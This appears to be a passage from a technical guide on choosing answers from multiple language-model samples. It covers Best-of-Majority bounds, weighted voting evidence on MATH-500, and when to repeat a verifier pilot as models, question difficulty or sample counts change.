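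Di and colleagues' own method, Best-of-Majority, discards rare answers and returns the highest-scoring one left. If the scores have mean squared error ε² over the model's samples, the score of an answer with probability w can be off by at most ε/√w, since a larger error would push the mean above ε². With enough samples, every answer that survives the cutoff has at least a quarter of the correct answer's probability u, so its score is off by at most 2ε/√u, a limit that doesn't grow with n. At ε = 0.05 and u = 0.25, this limit is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same ε, best-of-n with 400 samples may return an answer with probability 1/400, whose score can be off by as much as 1. Di and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on Best-of-Majority's worst case by more than a constant factor.

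In the MATH-500 results given earlier, the best cutoff beat a plain vote by only one percentage point, or five questions. Even that gain is exaggerated, because the best cutoff was picked using its score on the same 500 questions. Four of the five cutoffs beat the vote, and one did slightly worse.

Evidence for other weighted votes is mixed too. Di and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which weighting by reward scores improved on a plain vote. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), weighting by the model's own confidence gets more from each sample, but such weights gave no significant improvement in Althoubi's tests, described earlier. Anyone who records scores during a pilot can test any of these weighted votes on the logged samples, without drawing new ones.

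### When to repeat the pilot

Changing the model that writes the answers requires a new pilot even if the verifier stays the same, because p and the most common answers change, and f often does too. The HumanEval tests, for example, missed a much larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's. A new version of the verifier also requires a new pilot. A price change doesn't, because the developer can recalculate the costs from the same log.

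Pilot results can be misleading if the new questions are harder or of a different kind. One can check for this without knowing the correct answers by measuring the share of answers the verifier accepts and how often two samples for the same question agree. If either differs greatly from its pilot value, something that affects the choice has probably changed. Stable values don't rule out a change, because a fall in p and a rise in f can leave the acceptance rate the same.

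A much larger n also calls for a new pilot, because rare false acceptances can start to matter. Suppose a verifier accepted none of the 300 wrong answers in a pilot. Its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 1%, since a verifier with that rate would have a 5% chance of rejecting all 300. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.9, a 1% rate would hardly matter, because precision would still be 97%. But a developer who raises n to 1,000 probably wants to solve questions with p near 0.001, where precision would be only 8%. The new pilot should therefore include many samples from hard questions.
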